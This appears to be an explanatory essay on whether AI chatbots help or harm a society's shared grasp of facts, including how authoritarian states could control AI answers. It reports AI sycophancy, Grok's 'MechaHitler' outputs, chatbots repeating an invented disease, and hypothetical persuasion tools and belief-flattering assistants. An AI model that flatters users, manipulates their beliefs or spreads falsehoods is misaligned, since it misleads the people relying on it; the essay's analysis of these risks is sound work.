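# Whether AI makes collective knowledge better or worse, and how authoritarian control could make it worse

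## What the question is, and how AI comes between people and facts

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and the written summaries that Google places above its search results. Many people now learn about the world partly from these systems, and there is disagreement about whether societies that do so will come to agree on what is true or move away from the truth.

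Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI could develop, discussed its effect on knowledge in July 2024 on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. His best guess was that AI "comes out hugely in favour of improved epistemology", with people largely converging on the truth of factual questions wherever there is a truth to find. But he worried about states such as North Korea, China and Iran. A ruling party could define a "loyalty index", a score of political loyalty, and have AI maximize it, leaving the party's own leaders unable to judge the facts accurately.

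Shulman offered this as a guess. He called the evidence "tricky and mixed" on whether people will want honest AI or AI that shores up what they already believe, and he expected the overall result to be either much better or much worse than the present. He was talking mostly about systems far more capable than those of 2024. Since then the audience for AI answers has passed a billion people, so researchers can check parts of the forecast against what people and models do. The forecast claims both that people will agree and that they will be right, and one could be true without the other.

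Collective epistemology is how a society finds out what is true, spreads it and corrects its errors. Take a town with too much lead in its tap water. Nobody can taste lead, so no resident is likely to find out alone. A technician from the water utility draws samples, and a laboratory measures them. The utility or a local reporter publishes the result. Few residents could repeat the test, so they decide whether to believe the result mostly by judging who is telling them. If the laboratory made a mistake, somebody has to notice and get a correction to the people who heard the first report. A failure at any step can leave the town ignorant. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman recalled a failure at the first step, when the US Centers for Disease Control botched its own COVID-19 test early in the pandemic and meanwhile prevented others from testing.

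Most of what anyone knows about the wider world is secondhand. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people depend on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. They think LLMs are taking over some of that work by selecting the information people receive, often in place of search. An AI-mediated information environment is one in which people learn much of what they know from AI answers, summaries and feeds instead of the original sources. In the town, a resident who used to read the utility's notice now asks a chatbot whether the water is safe.

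### Agreement and truth

Convergence means that people's beliefs about facts move closer together, whether or not they move towards the truth. Accuracy is how closely beliefs or answers match the facts. Suppose the water contains 20 parts per billion of lead. In one town everybody believes the figure is 5, so they agree completely but are all off by 15. In a second town half the residents believe it is 10 and half believe it is 30. They disagree sharply and each is off by 10, but the average of their beliefs is exactly right.

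A standard identity in statistics ties the two ideas together:

average squared error of individuals = (error of the average belief)² + variance of beliefs

For the first town this gives 225 = 225 + 0, and for the second 100 = 0 + 100. Convergence shrinks the variance but does not by itself change the other term. If a chatbot brought everyone in the second town to a single figure, their average squared error would fall if that figure lay within 10 of the truth and rise if it lay further away. So a survey showing that beliefs have converged does not by itself show that they have become more accurate.

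The average in the second town was right because people erred in opposite directions. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several sources make together, don't cancel out in this way, so the sources' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This matters for AI because there are few leading developers, their systems are trained on overlapping text, and the people who build them come from one small labour market. *Are you there Grok?*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, argues that a handful of AI systems may be restoring a shared reality, but concedes that a shared reality need not be a true one.

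All this applies to questions that have a factual answer, such as how much lead is in the water. Whether the town should raise taxes to replace its pipes depends partly on what people value, and agreement on that is a separate issue.

### How an AI answer is made

Suppose the resident asks an AI system whether the local tap water is safe to drink. The reply depends on the text the model was first trained on, its further training, what the system retrieves from the web, and the developer's instructions. Different people influence each of these.

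In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. As Marchal and colleagues explain, the parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world, which users can retrieve by asking questions. This is how the model learns general knowledge, such as that lead harms children and that old pipes can shed it. The developer has the most influence over what the model learns, because it selects the text. According to The Argument, the biggest sources in the dataset behind two older model families, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama, include Google Patents, Wikipedia, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals, and newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the dataset than of the internet. This kind of selection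 probably improves accuracy. Outsiders also affect what the model learns. A volunteer who corrects a Wikipedia article improves the text slightly, but someone who fills the web with false pages, or a government that decides what may appear in print, can make it much worse.

Post-training shapes how the model answers. People write examples of good replies, or compare replies and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of reply they prefer. The Argument says the resulting models usually lean towards mainstream expert opinion and hedge a good deal. Careful raters can teach a model to admit that it does not have the latest test result. But if careless raters favour replies that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It may then politely agree with a resident who writes that the lead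 scare is a hoax. A government with power over the developer can use the same step to have the model trained to refuse questions or give set answers on subjects the government chooses.

Neither kind of training can supply a test result from last week, so many chatbots search the web for it. The system turns the question into search queries and passes the pages it finds to the model, which writes a reply from them. The answer then depends on which pages exist, which of them the search index ranks highly, and which publishers let the system read their sites. A utility that posts its results in plain language improves the answer. A seller of water filters can distort it by writing pages to climb the rankings, and an official can do more damage by deleting the notice. The search index may also belong to another company. Reporters at The Verge think OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably relies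 heavily on Microsoft's Bing alongside its own index, according to a Chinese summary of their story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026). If so, Microsoft's ranking decisions affect OpenAI's answers.

Last, the developer writes instructions that the model receives with the user's question and that the user usually does not see. These instructions can require the model to cite its sources or avoid certain topics. This is the easiest place to intervene, because a developer can change the answers for every user at once by rewriting a few lines. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, as The Argument recounts, Grok was producing praise of Hitler under the name MechaHitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

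The original developer does not always control what a model says. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so whoever runs it can redo the post-training, choose the search index and write the instructions. Users also influence the answers, since a chatbot will generally give the best case for either side of a question on request. The user sees only the finished text. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gave the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets advice that suits OpenAI. Nothing in the reply would show whether the evidence, the training or a hidden instruction had produced that advice.

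### How many people get their facts this way

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but the number of distinct people is probably lower. In a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers counted log-ins, plus browser cookies for visitors without an account, so one person could be counted several times. It is unclear whether the company still counts that way, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

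Google reaches even more people. It says its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, has more than 1 billion (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*). The summaries appear automatically, so many of their users never decided to consult an AI. The Decoder reported that Google's separate Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026.

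OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many search queries as Google. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and adds that traffic data show something different. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*), so the ratio is rough.

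Far fewer people use AI for news. The University of Oxford says its Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's 2026 report. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% call AI their main source. The weekly share is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. The growth comes largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe; Press Gazette reported that use for news is not rising in the UK and the US. These figures understate how far AI shapes what people take to be true, since most facts that people look up are not news. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), based on a survey of six countries a year earlier, found that 24% used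 AI weekly to look for information of some kind and 6% used it for news.

Some people already use chatbots as referees. A third of those who use them for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, the Reuters Institute found, which comes to roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. On Musk's social network X, users ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a post is true. The Argument gives the example of a user who wanted to know whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030. (They were not.)

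It is hard to say how much of this checking goes back to original sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news story. Only 9% there use chatbots for news, so that is a little under half of the users. Those who do click are more likely than search engine users to say they want to verify something. But people may overstate such habits. The Argument reports that when the Pew Research Center observed people's Google use in March 2025, an AI summary at the top of the results made them half as likely to click on a link. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get there, compared with 17% of those who do not. The survey cannot show whether trust or use comes first.

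### How states controlled information before AI

Governments were interfering with chains of testing, reporting, trust and correction like the town's long before chatbots existed. Information control is a state's use of censorship, propaganda and pressure on those who publish or build information systems. It usually protects an official line, the set of claims that a ruling party or government requires people to repeat or leave unchallenged. Censorship removes reports or blocks access to them. Soviet censors read newspapers and books before publication, and China blocks foreign sites such as Google and Wikipedia. Flooding makes reports hard to find, as when paid commentators fill a forum with cheerful or irrelevant posts. Fear stops people from reporting at all. A technician who expects prison for publishing the lead result will keep it secret. But frightened people also keep things from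 their superiors, which creates the ruler's information problem, the difficulty rulers have in learning the truth from people who are afraid to tell them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman raised the possibility that local officials in Wuhan delayed passing the first news of COVID-19 to their superiors, partly to protect their careers. If they did, China's leaders lost time against an outbreak they had good reason to stop.

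## The view that AI will bring people to agree on the facts

Shulman thinks trustworthy AI advisers could have changed what a nervous official in Wuhan did, along with much of what went wrong later in the pandemic. In 2026 several other writers reached a similar optimism by another route, mostly by comparing chatbots with social media. Between them they make five claims:

1. Many disputed questions have an answer that someone can find, and AI will be good at finding it.
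2. People who ask the same question will get much the same answer, whoever they are and whichever system they use.
3. That answer will lie close to expert opinion, and expert opinion is right more often than the sources people would otherwise use.
4. Enough people will believe the answer, or enough powerful people will act on it, to make a difference.
5. Companies will earn more from accurate AI than from AI that flatters or misleads.

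People will agree more if they hear the same answer and believe it. What they agree on will be true only if the other claims also hold.

### Shulman on good advice and who would take it

Shulman expects AI to make the most difference in mental work, which journalists, scientists, civil servants and voters all do. He includes matters that people now leave to judgement, such as what a foreign government intends or how a new law will work out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared this kind of knowledge to the germ theory of disease, which he would expect any advanced society to have. He was unsure whether people would suppress findings they disliked, and whether good advice would arrive and earn trust in time for the early decisions about AI.

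His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, however clever the adviser. Shulman replied that these questions can't be hopeless, because some people already forecast events better than others. That seems right, but AI might match the best human forecasters and improve little after that. Shulman also grants that politicians have trouble telling who the good forecasters are, and that the public has even more. He hopes AI will be easier to judge, because people may be able to inspect an AI system more closely than they can a human adviser.

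Shulman's extended example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion in damage. Specialists already knew from SARS and MERS that coronaviruses were dangerous, and Shulman thinks it would have been reasonable to spend tens of billions of dollars a year, or even $100 billion, on prevention. Spending $100 billion a year breaks even if it removes a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The money could have bought sensors and surveillance networks able to identify the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

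Local officials may have held back the first reports of the outbreak to protect their careers. Under Shulman's proposal, national leaders would have AI forecasts of how far the outbreak could spread, what it could cost and how badly it could damage the party, based on newspapers and the muddled reports from below. Local officials would also have an AI adviser, which would recommend whatever best served the country as a whole. An official who followed its advice and reported the outbreak could point to that advice if anyone complained later. Shulman argues that this would make reporting the safer choice, since bureaucrats mostly try to avoid blame. But it would protect officials only if their superiors trusted the same adviser and accepted its advice as an excuse, which leaders who punish bad news regardless would not do.

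With an early warning, governments could have stopped flights out of the area and learned whether their contact tracing was good enough to contain the virus. In the United States, where the CDC was delaying testing, an adviser the president trusted could have shown him how the delay would affect his chances of re-election.

Shulman's vaccine example also depends on politicians' self-interest. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, should have had at least ten times the money. He says European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Politicians hesitated partly because they would look foolish if they bought a vaccine that failed. If everyone could see that a trusted AI system, which he calls HonestGPT, recommended buying, they would look foolish if they refused.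 A president who asked the system how to get vaccines out before the election would also have learned about challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. The system could have listed the likely delays in advance, including committees breaking for the weekend before reaching a decision. Shulman thinks all this would have brought vaccines months earlier.

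Much of this is hindsight. Shulman's best answer is that some people saw the point about vaccines at the time. He says those who understood the science best were the most likely to think a vaccine could come quickly, while others relied too much on how slow earlier trials had been. But he has picked cases where the well-informed were right. An adviser that was just as trusted but wrong would have led every official who relied on it toward the same mistake.

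Shulman does not need everyone to listen. Leaders want policies that work, or that are at least popular, and they can have allies build or audit their AI. Wiblin pointed out that an opposition party might use its own AI to work out how to slow a vaccine down and make the president lose. Shulman answered that most people would find this horrible if they noticed it, so the tactic depends on voters blaming the wrong side. Voters could ask an AI which party would leave them better off in four years, and which of their past troubles were the government's fault. (A hurricane is not, but a botched response to one is.)

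He thinks that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously, the political effect would be enormous. That is plausible in a close two-party race, because the gap between the parties changes by ten points when 5% of voters switch from one to the other. But these voters would all have to switch in the same direction, so their AI systems would have to give them similar advice.

### Why people would hear the same answer

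Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, an essay from early 2026, sorts communication technologies by whether they make people's views of reality diverge or converge. He argues that the printing press made them diverge, because it let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could and let scholars compare texts and find contradictions. Social media has the same effect because each user gets a personal feed. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and with so few competitors, none of them gained much by being different.

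Matthews groups LLMs with television because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. His main example comes from Minneapolis, where Jonathan Ross, a US immigration agent, shot and killed Renee Good in her car in January 2026. When the investor Paul Graham commented on the killing on X, many right-wing people in the technology industry attacked him, and people in the replies asked Grok to settle the matter. Grok's answer was that Good had not been trying to run Ross over. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), Grok also contradicted Musk himself, who had claimed that she "tried to run people over". Matthews says Claude, GPT and Gemini models give similar answers.

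Grok also told a user that Ross had not been justified in using lethal force, but that is partly a legal and moral judgement, so agreement on it would not be agreement on a fact. The case is only one event, and people had filmed it. As Vox remarks, anyone who had looked at Grok during its MechaHitler episode might have concluded that AI was a "Nazifying" technology. Larger tests of whether models agree are more informative. In one, covering 1.6 million fact-checking requests on X, Grok and its rival Perplexity agreed in a majority of cases.

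The Argument attributes the similarity to how few organizations make these systems. Besides the overlapping text and the shared pool of researchers, it points out that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware for a leading model. Users are also concentrated. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) reports that searching for information is the most common use, at 42% of adults. Many people also stop at the AI's answer. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when Google showed an AI summary.

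The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, describes how a common source would bring people's views closer together. A Democrat who talks politics mostly with other Democrats hears their average view, but when talking to an AI hears something closer to the average view of the whole country. If the AI is persuasive at all, that person moves towards the middle.

Take again the town where the water holds 20 parts per billion of lead, and half the residents believe the figure is 10 and half believe it is 30. Suppose each of them moves some fraction *w* of the way towards what a chatbot tells them:

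new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × the chatbot's answer

If everyone gets the same answer, the variance of their beliefs shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of what it was, whatever the answer is. If they all move halfway, the variance falls from 100 to 25. If the chatbot's answer was 26, the residents now believe 18 or 28, and their average squared error has fallen from 100 to 34. If the answer was 40, they believe 25 or 35, and the error has risen to 125, although they agree just as closely. If the chatbot tells each half of the town what that half already believes, nobody moves. Smith says in a footnote that getting people to agree and getting them to be right are "different tasks".

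Matthews worries most about chatbots that adapt to the user, which can be sycophantic enough to support a person's delusions. He guesses that this affects a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages is pushing companies to fix it, but he admits he does not know. A user can also ask for the best case for one side. The Argument replies that AI is similar to printing, where a few institutions controlled what got printed even though the books differed wildly. But the comparison also gives some reason to doubt that AI will bring agreement. Printing helped standardize English and run modern states, as The Argument says, but it is Matthews's classic case of a technology that drove people apart, and The Argument itself mentions the millions who died in the religious conflicts that followed.

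Smith's history suggests that the number of suppliers matters more than the medium. In the 1930s, American radio carried Charles Coughlin, who called Hitler a hero. Smith thinks divisive figures like Coughlin lost their place because big newspapers gained local monopolies and the limited broadcast spectrum kept competitors off the air. Cable television and the web later let such figures return. If he is right, AI will bring people to agree only while a few similar systems dominate. The Argument notes that older models already run on a single workstation, but argues that the cost of training new ones will keep the field small.

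### Why the answer would come from experts

The British philosopher Dan Williams makes a bolder claim about where people would end up. His essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to 3 March 2026, calls LLMs a "technocratising force". By this he means that they "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a line quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

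The word "back" is used because chatbots restore something like the gatekeepers that social media removed. In an October 2025 essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams had argued that people exaggerate how far viral content manipulates the public. He thought social media mattered more because it removed the editors and other gatekeepers who used to decide which opinions got a hearing. Popular ideas that elites had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack medicine, could then find an audience.

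Smith predicts that AI answers will reflect the country's average opinion, while Williams predicts that they will reflect expert opinion. These answers will differ wherever most people disagree with the specialists. The way models are trained supports Williams's prediction, since both the choice of text and post-training tilt them towards expert opinion. The Argument adds that when chatbots get things wrong, they tend to resemble a confused Wikipedia editor more than a conspiracy forum. If so, their mistakes will be less wild than those on social media, but also more alike.

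Williams also expects people to listen to chatbots. An expert on television can say that vaccines do not cause autism, but cannot address each viewer's reason for doubting it. A chatbot can go through the evidence on that point and answer follow-up questions for as long as the person likes. Experts can also be rude or condescending, which makes agreeing with them feel humiliating, whereas chatbots are usually polite. Vox adds that the conversation is private, so nobody sees the person back down. These are good reasons to expect chatbots to persuade people, but they apply equally to a chatbot that is wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for and against conspiracy theories.

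Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, is optimistic for nearly the opposite reason. He expects AI to weaken the authority of individual experts, because ordinary people will be able to check what experts say. He recalls the French scientist Didier Raoult, who became famous in 2020 for promoting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Raoult's first study did not assign patients to treatment at random, and its final analysis left out several who had done badly. A second, with 80 patients, had no control group. Few laypeople could have spotted these flaws themselves, but when Page recently asked ChatGPT about the drug, he got a clear answer in plain English.

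Page asked the chatbot after the journal had retracted the first paper, so it could report a settled verdict. The useful test would be a question asked in March 2020. A good model might have identified the missing control group even then. But a chatbot that relies on what experts generally think can show that one expert departs from the consensus and still repeat a mistake that most experts share.

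According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs might reduce the variety of views in society. He compares LLMs to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, bodies of experts who would establish the facts and explain them to the public. Critics thought Lippmann trusted experts too readily, and Williams says that problem remains.

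Network television had the same weakness. Its reporters relied on officials and people from respected institutions, so they rarely aired views that those people did not hold. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that a few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble. Matthews calls the consensus of those years "limited and slanted", and according to Vox, it helped the US government wage a war on the basis of lies. Vox also warns that if chatbots bring everyone round to the experts' view, their honest mistakes could become harder to detect.

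Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own experience of using LLMs, according to Hvylya. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media (Hvylya).

### Why companies would sell accurate answers

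This view assumes that developers will keep making AI that aims at accuracy. Williams thinks competition will lead them to do so. AI companies hope to profit from selling expert-level intelligence, and a model that spread partisan falsehoods would be a worse product and expose its maker to lawsuits and embarrassment. A social network loses nothing when a flat-Earth video becomes popular, but Vox points out that a law firm will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong. Kotran agrees that developers build for business customers first and that everyone else benefits as a result.

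The last step of this argument is doubtful, because a company could sell accurate answers to lawyers and comforting ones to everybody else. Vox replies that this is hard in practice, because bias in one area tends to make a model less useful in others, and cites Musk's trouble with Grok as evidence. But lawyers pay for accuracy because a false citation can lose them a case. Someone who gets a pleasing but false account of a distant shooting may never find out, and loses little by believing it. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, add that a company whose free product is funded by advertising earns its money by holding people's attention. Roper thinks the companies that own these systems have less interest than newspapers do in challenging the powerful. The commercial argument is therefore strong for business users and for errors that customers notice.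 On political questions, which matter most for whether a society agrees, it is probably the weakest part of the optimistic case.

Shulman thought in 2024 that most people would prefer honest AI, other things being equal, if they could clearly tell it from dishonest AI. Hardly anyone wants a service that openly promises to lie to them, he said, and even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, which means "truth". He acknowledged that many New York Times readers, for example, like to have their opinions confirmed, but said they also want a source that seems rigorous.

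But Shulman also observed that when people can choose their news, they tend to choose outlets that support what they already believe, and that those who follow politics most closely often do it for the pleasure of cheering on their side. Such a person might decide that their religion or politics cannot be mistaken, notice that the supposedly honest AI keeps undermining it, and ask for one that helps them keep their good values, rather than one that lies. Shulman imagines a product that reasons normally about whether a tap will turn on but differently about its owner's faith. He suggests that one of its early effects would be to stop the owner thinking about how it came to work that way.

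## The view that AI will make shared knowledge worse without anyone intending it

Shulman's faith-protecting assistant could exist without anyone intending to deceive, because the customer who wants it and the company that sells it can both think they are doing something decent. Other writers describe more ways that ordinary uses of AI could leave a society knowing less. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI endangers "humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs". The paper's thirty authors include Costello and Pelrine, who ran the study of AI arguments about conspiracy theories.

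### Cheap advocates for fringe claims

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that creationists can find only a tiny number of scientists to speak for them. AI removes this shortage, because anyone could have a model write textbooks arguing that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, write replies to geologists, and keep it all consistent. Shulman expects this "superabundant cognitive labour" to make propaganda for niche positions deeper and more appealing than their few human supporters could make it.

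The argument assumes that the shortage of thorough-looking defences of false claims helped people judge those claims, and it probably did. Most people can't assess the evidence from radioactive dating, but they can notice that hardly any geologist defends a young Earth and that the defences look thin. A polished library of creationist geology removes only the second clue, so the damage depends on whether people judge a case by how thorough it looks or by who supports it.

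The shortage of able defenders also holds back some true claims. Shulman remarks that views popular among the kind of people who become journalists are much cheaper to produce and spread. Cheap labour would help true claims that journalists dislike just as much as it would help false ones.

AI also makes false claims easier to refute. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) suggests that AI debunking works because the model can assemble whatever facts a conversation needs, which most human experts probably could not do. But this helps only believers who have such a conversation, and someone who has asked for an assistant that protects their belief may never have one. Wiblin hoped that such people are a minority. He said that many people take no great interest in religion or politics, and that for most people the thought of closing themselves off to contrary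 information "creeps them out enormously". Shulman said he also had a lot of hope for that.

### More claims to check

*The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how verification could become harder. In fields where checking is difficult, AI can produce large amounts of plausible but wrong text without being equally able to help people identify which parts are right. The effect depends on how fast checking grows compared with writing. For example, if AI lets people write ten times as many plausible papers but lets reviewers check only twice as many, the share of papers checked falls to a fifth of what it was.

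*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, reports that preprints (papers no journal has yet reviewed) described an apparently invented disease, bixonimania, under the name of a researcher who does not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Whatever the inventor intended, most of the people who spread the claim were presumably just looking something up. Anyone who checked one chatbot against another could have found that they agreed, because both had drawn on the same preprints. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a false claim can spread from a chatbot into research.

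Realistic fake video or audio of the head of the water utility admitting to a cover-up might also fool a town. A reader's comment on Forethought's article points out that fakes do harm even when nobody believes them, because people correctly recognise that they can't tell what is real. People would then trust a genuine recording of a cover-up less.

Forethought also expects ideas to spread and change faster as AI systems produce and relay more of them, which could favour ideas that grab attention over ideas that are true. Faster spread also lets a false story reach more people before it is corrected. If a correction takes three days, an audience that doubles every day will have grown eightfold by then, while one that doubles every twelve hours will have grown sixty-four-fold. AI can also speed up corrections, as when someone on X asks Grok about a post within minutes of seeing it.

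The reader who commented on the article thinks the largest part of collective epistemology may be getting people to try to understand things accurately. The reader thinks most of the remaining work is checking, and that AI helps mainly by providing far more clerical labour for it. A model can trace a claim back through the articles that repeated it and collect the best arguments on each side. Forethought suggests that tools for tracing a claim's origin favour the defender, since origins are hard to fake. Such a tool would have worked well on bixonimania, because the claim traced back to a researcher nobody could find. It would be less useful against a paper by a real scientist who made an honest mistake in the analysis.

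### When a convincing argument stops being a good sign

Warnings about AI persuasion are older than ChatGPT. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagined chatbots that companies first optimise to keep millions of users talking and then retrain to change their minds. He also imagined "coaches" that read everything known about a person and advise someone else on how to win that person over. These tools could learn constantly from a whole population, whereas propagandists used to learn slowly from noisy signals. Kokotajlo expected defences to improve too, and predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He thought it possible but improbable that truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because two decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect. He allowed that people might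 make it happen in some fields by setting the rules of debate.

Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), thought the larger danger might come after developers had in some narrow sense solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. People might still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasive AI from doing harm.

The philosopher Ari Deller turns the worry into an argument about knowledge in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

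1. People can tell when an argument has persuaded them, but often can't tell whether its conclusion is true. Developers can therefore train a model to persuade more easily than they can train it to be truthful.
2. Models will become far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, so they will be able to argue convincingly for almost anything.
3. People will form more and more of their beliefs from such arguments. Many of the arguments that convince them will be bad ones, with a false conclusion or reasons that don't support it.
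4. Finding an argument convincing will then no longer be a good sign that it is a good argument.
5. People will therefore lack warrant, meaning adequate grounds, for beliefs they reach through argument. Even the true ones will not be knowledge.

Philosophers call the discovery in step 4 an undercutting defeater. It means the evidence no longer supports the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If a resident learns that a home test kit turns green whatever is in the water, a green result is no longer a reason to drink the water, though it may be safe. Deller compares this to identifying diamonds. Jewellers could do so by testing how well a stone conducts heat until the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, which passes the same test. Deller predicts that a large share of convincing arguments will be mistaken, which is a stronger claim than the old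 sceptical worry that any argument might be.

Some arithmetic shows what the conclusion depends on. Let *G* and *B* be the numbers of good and bad arguments in circulation, and *p* and *q* the fractions of each that readers find convincing:

share of convincing arguments that are good = *Gp* / (*Gp* + *Bq*)

Suppose there are 200 good arguments and 800 bad ones, and careful readers find 60% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones convincing. They are then convinced by 120 good arguments and 40 bad ones, so 75% of the arguments that convince them are good. If AI makes the bad arguments as convincing as the good ones, 480 bad arguments convince them and the share falls to 20%. Good arguments also make up 20% of the full set, so finding an argument convincing no longer helps readers judge whether it is good.

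In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, McKenna (2026) accepts Deller's conclusion but thinks it does not require super-persuasive AI. Models already persuade about as well as people do, and they can write arguments for every side of a question at almost no cost. If the 800 bad arguments become 8,000 and readers stay just as careful, the share of convincing arguments that are good falls to 23%.

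That version works only if bad arguments multiply faster than good ones. If AI produces ten times as many of both, the share stays at 75%. McKenna's better point is that nobody can properly scrutinise more than a few arguments, so readers become less careful. If they now accept 30% of the bad arguments, the share drops to 33%, even though good arguments have multiplied just as fast. *Believe Me* (2026) describes a contest between AI systems and people, including elite debaters, that fits this explanation. The humans caught up only when the researchers limited the AI systems' responses to human length and speed.

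Quantity also explains why Deller's argument doesn't apply to human intellectuals. They argue persuasively for conclusions that can't all be true, so many of their arguments must be bad, yet few people would say that nobody can learn from them. McKenna thinks the difference is that humans produce persuasive arguments slowly and with effort.

Step 1 has some experimental support. According to an expert's comment published by Science Media Centre España, the techniques that make models most persuasive also make them less accurate. This step is weaker where people can check the answer, because developers can then train for truth as well. The super-persuasive AI in step 2 is still a forecast.

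Readers can also judge an argument partly by its source. Deller considers whether an evolved wariness protects people, and replies that either AI arguments get past it or it becomes so strict that it blocks good arguments too. Wariness about sources could avoid both problems. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers with limited time need evidence about a text as well as the text itself, and that human authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. By the same reasoning, people could trust a model with a good record on questions that were later settled. Deller's conclusion is therefore strongest when people judge arguments purely on their merits, and weaker when they can check the source's record.

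Relying on sources has a drawback, though. One remark Kokotajlo quotes at the start of his essay suggests that people without trusted filters would ignore sophisticated arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems friendly. If two groups trust different sources, people in one may never consider a good argument from the other.

### An assistant for each person

Matthews's comparison of LLMs with network television holds only until a user gives an LLM context, and a personal assistant has that context from the start. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* (2024), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu describe systems that learn what each user knows, likes and values, then find and rewrite information to match. In their example, an Ohio State football fan's assistant writes articles and podcasts about the team, along with conspiracy theories about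 a rival's cheating, to keep the fan engaged and buying. Generating text costs so little that another Ohio State fan gets different articles, and the two end up without a shared understanding of college football.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes a move from echo chambers to "epistemic atomisation". People in an echo chamber share material and standards of evidence, but someone who works through a question with a chatbot has a conversation that nobody else has, and may come away feeling more independent.

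The effect on accuracy depends on whether the assistants err in the same direction. Suppose each assistant in the town with 20 parts per billion of lead in its water makes its own random mistakes. The residents then disagree widely about the lead level, but their average estimate stays near 20. If the assistants all lean towards reassuring answers because those keep people subscribed, the average also falls.

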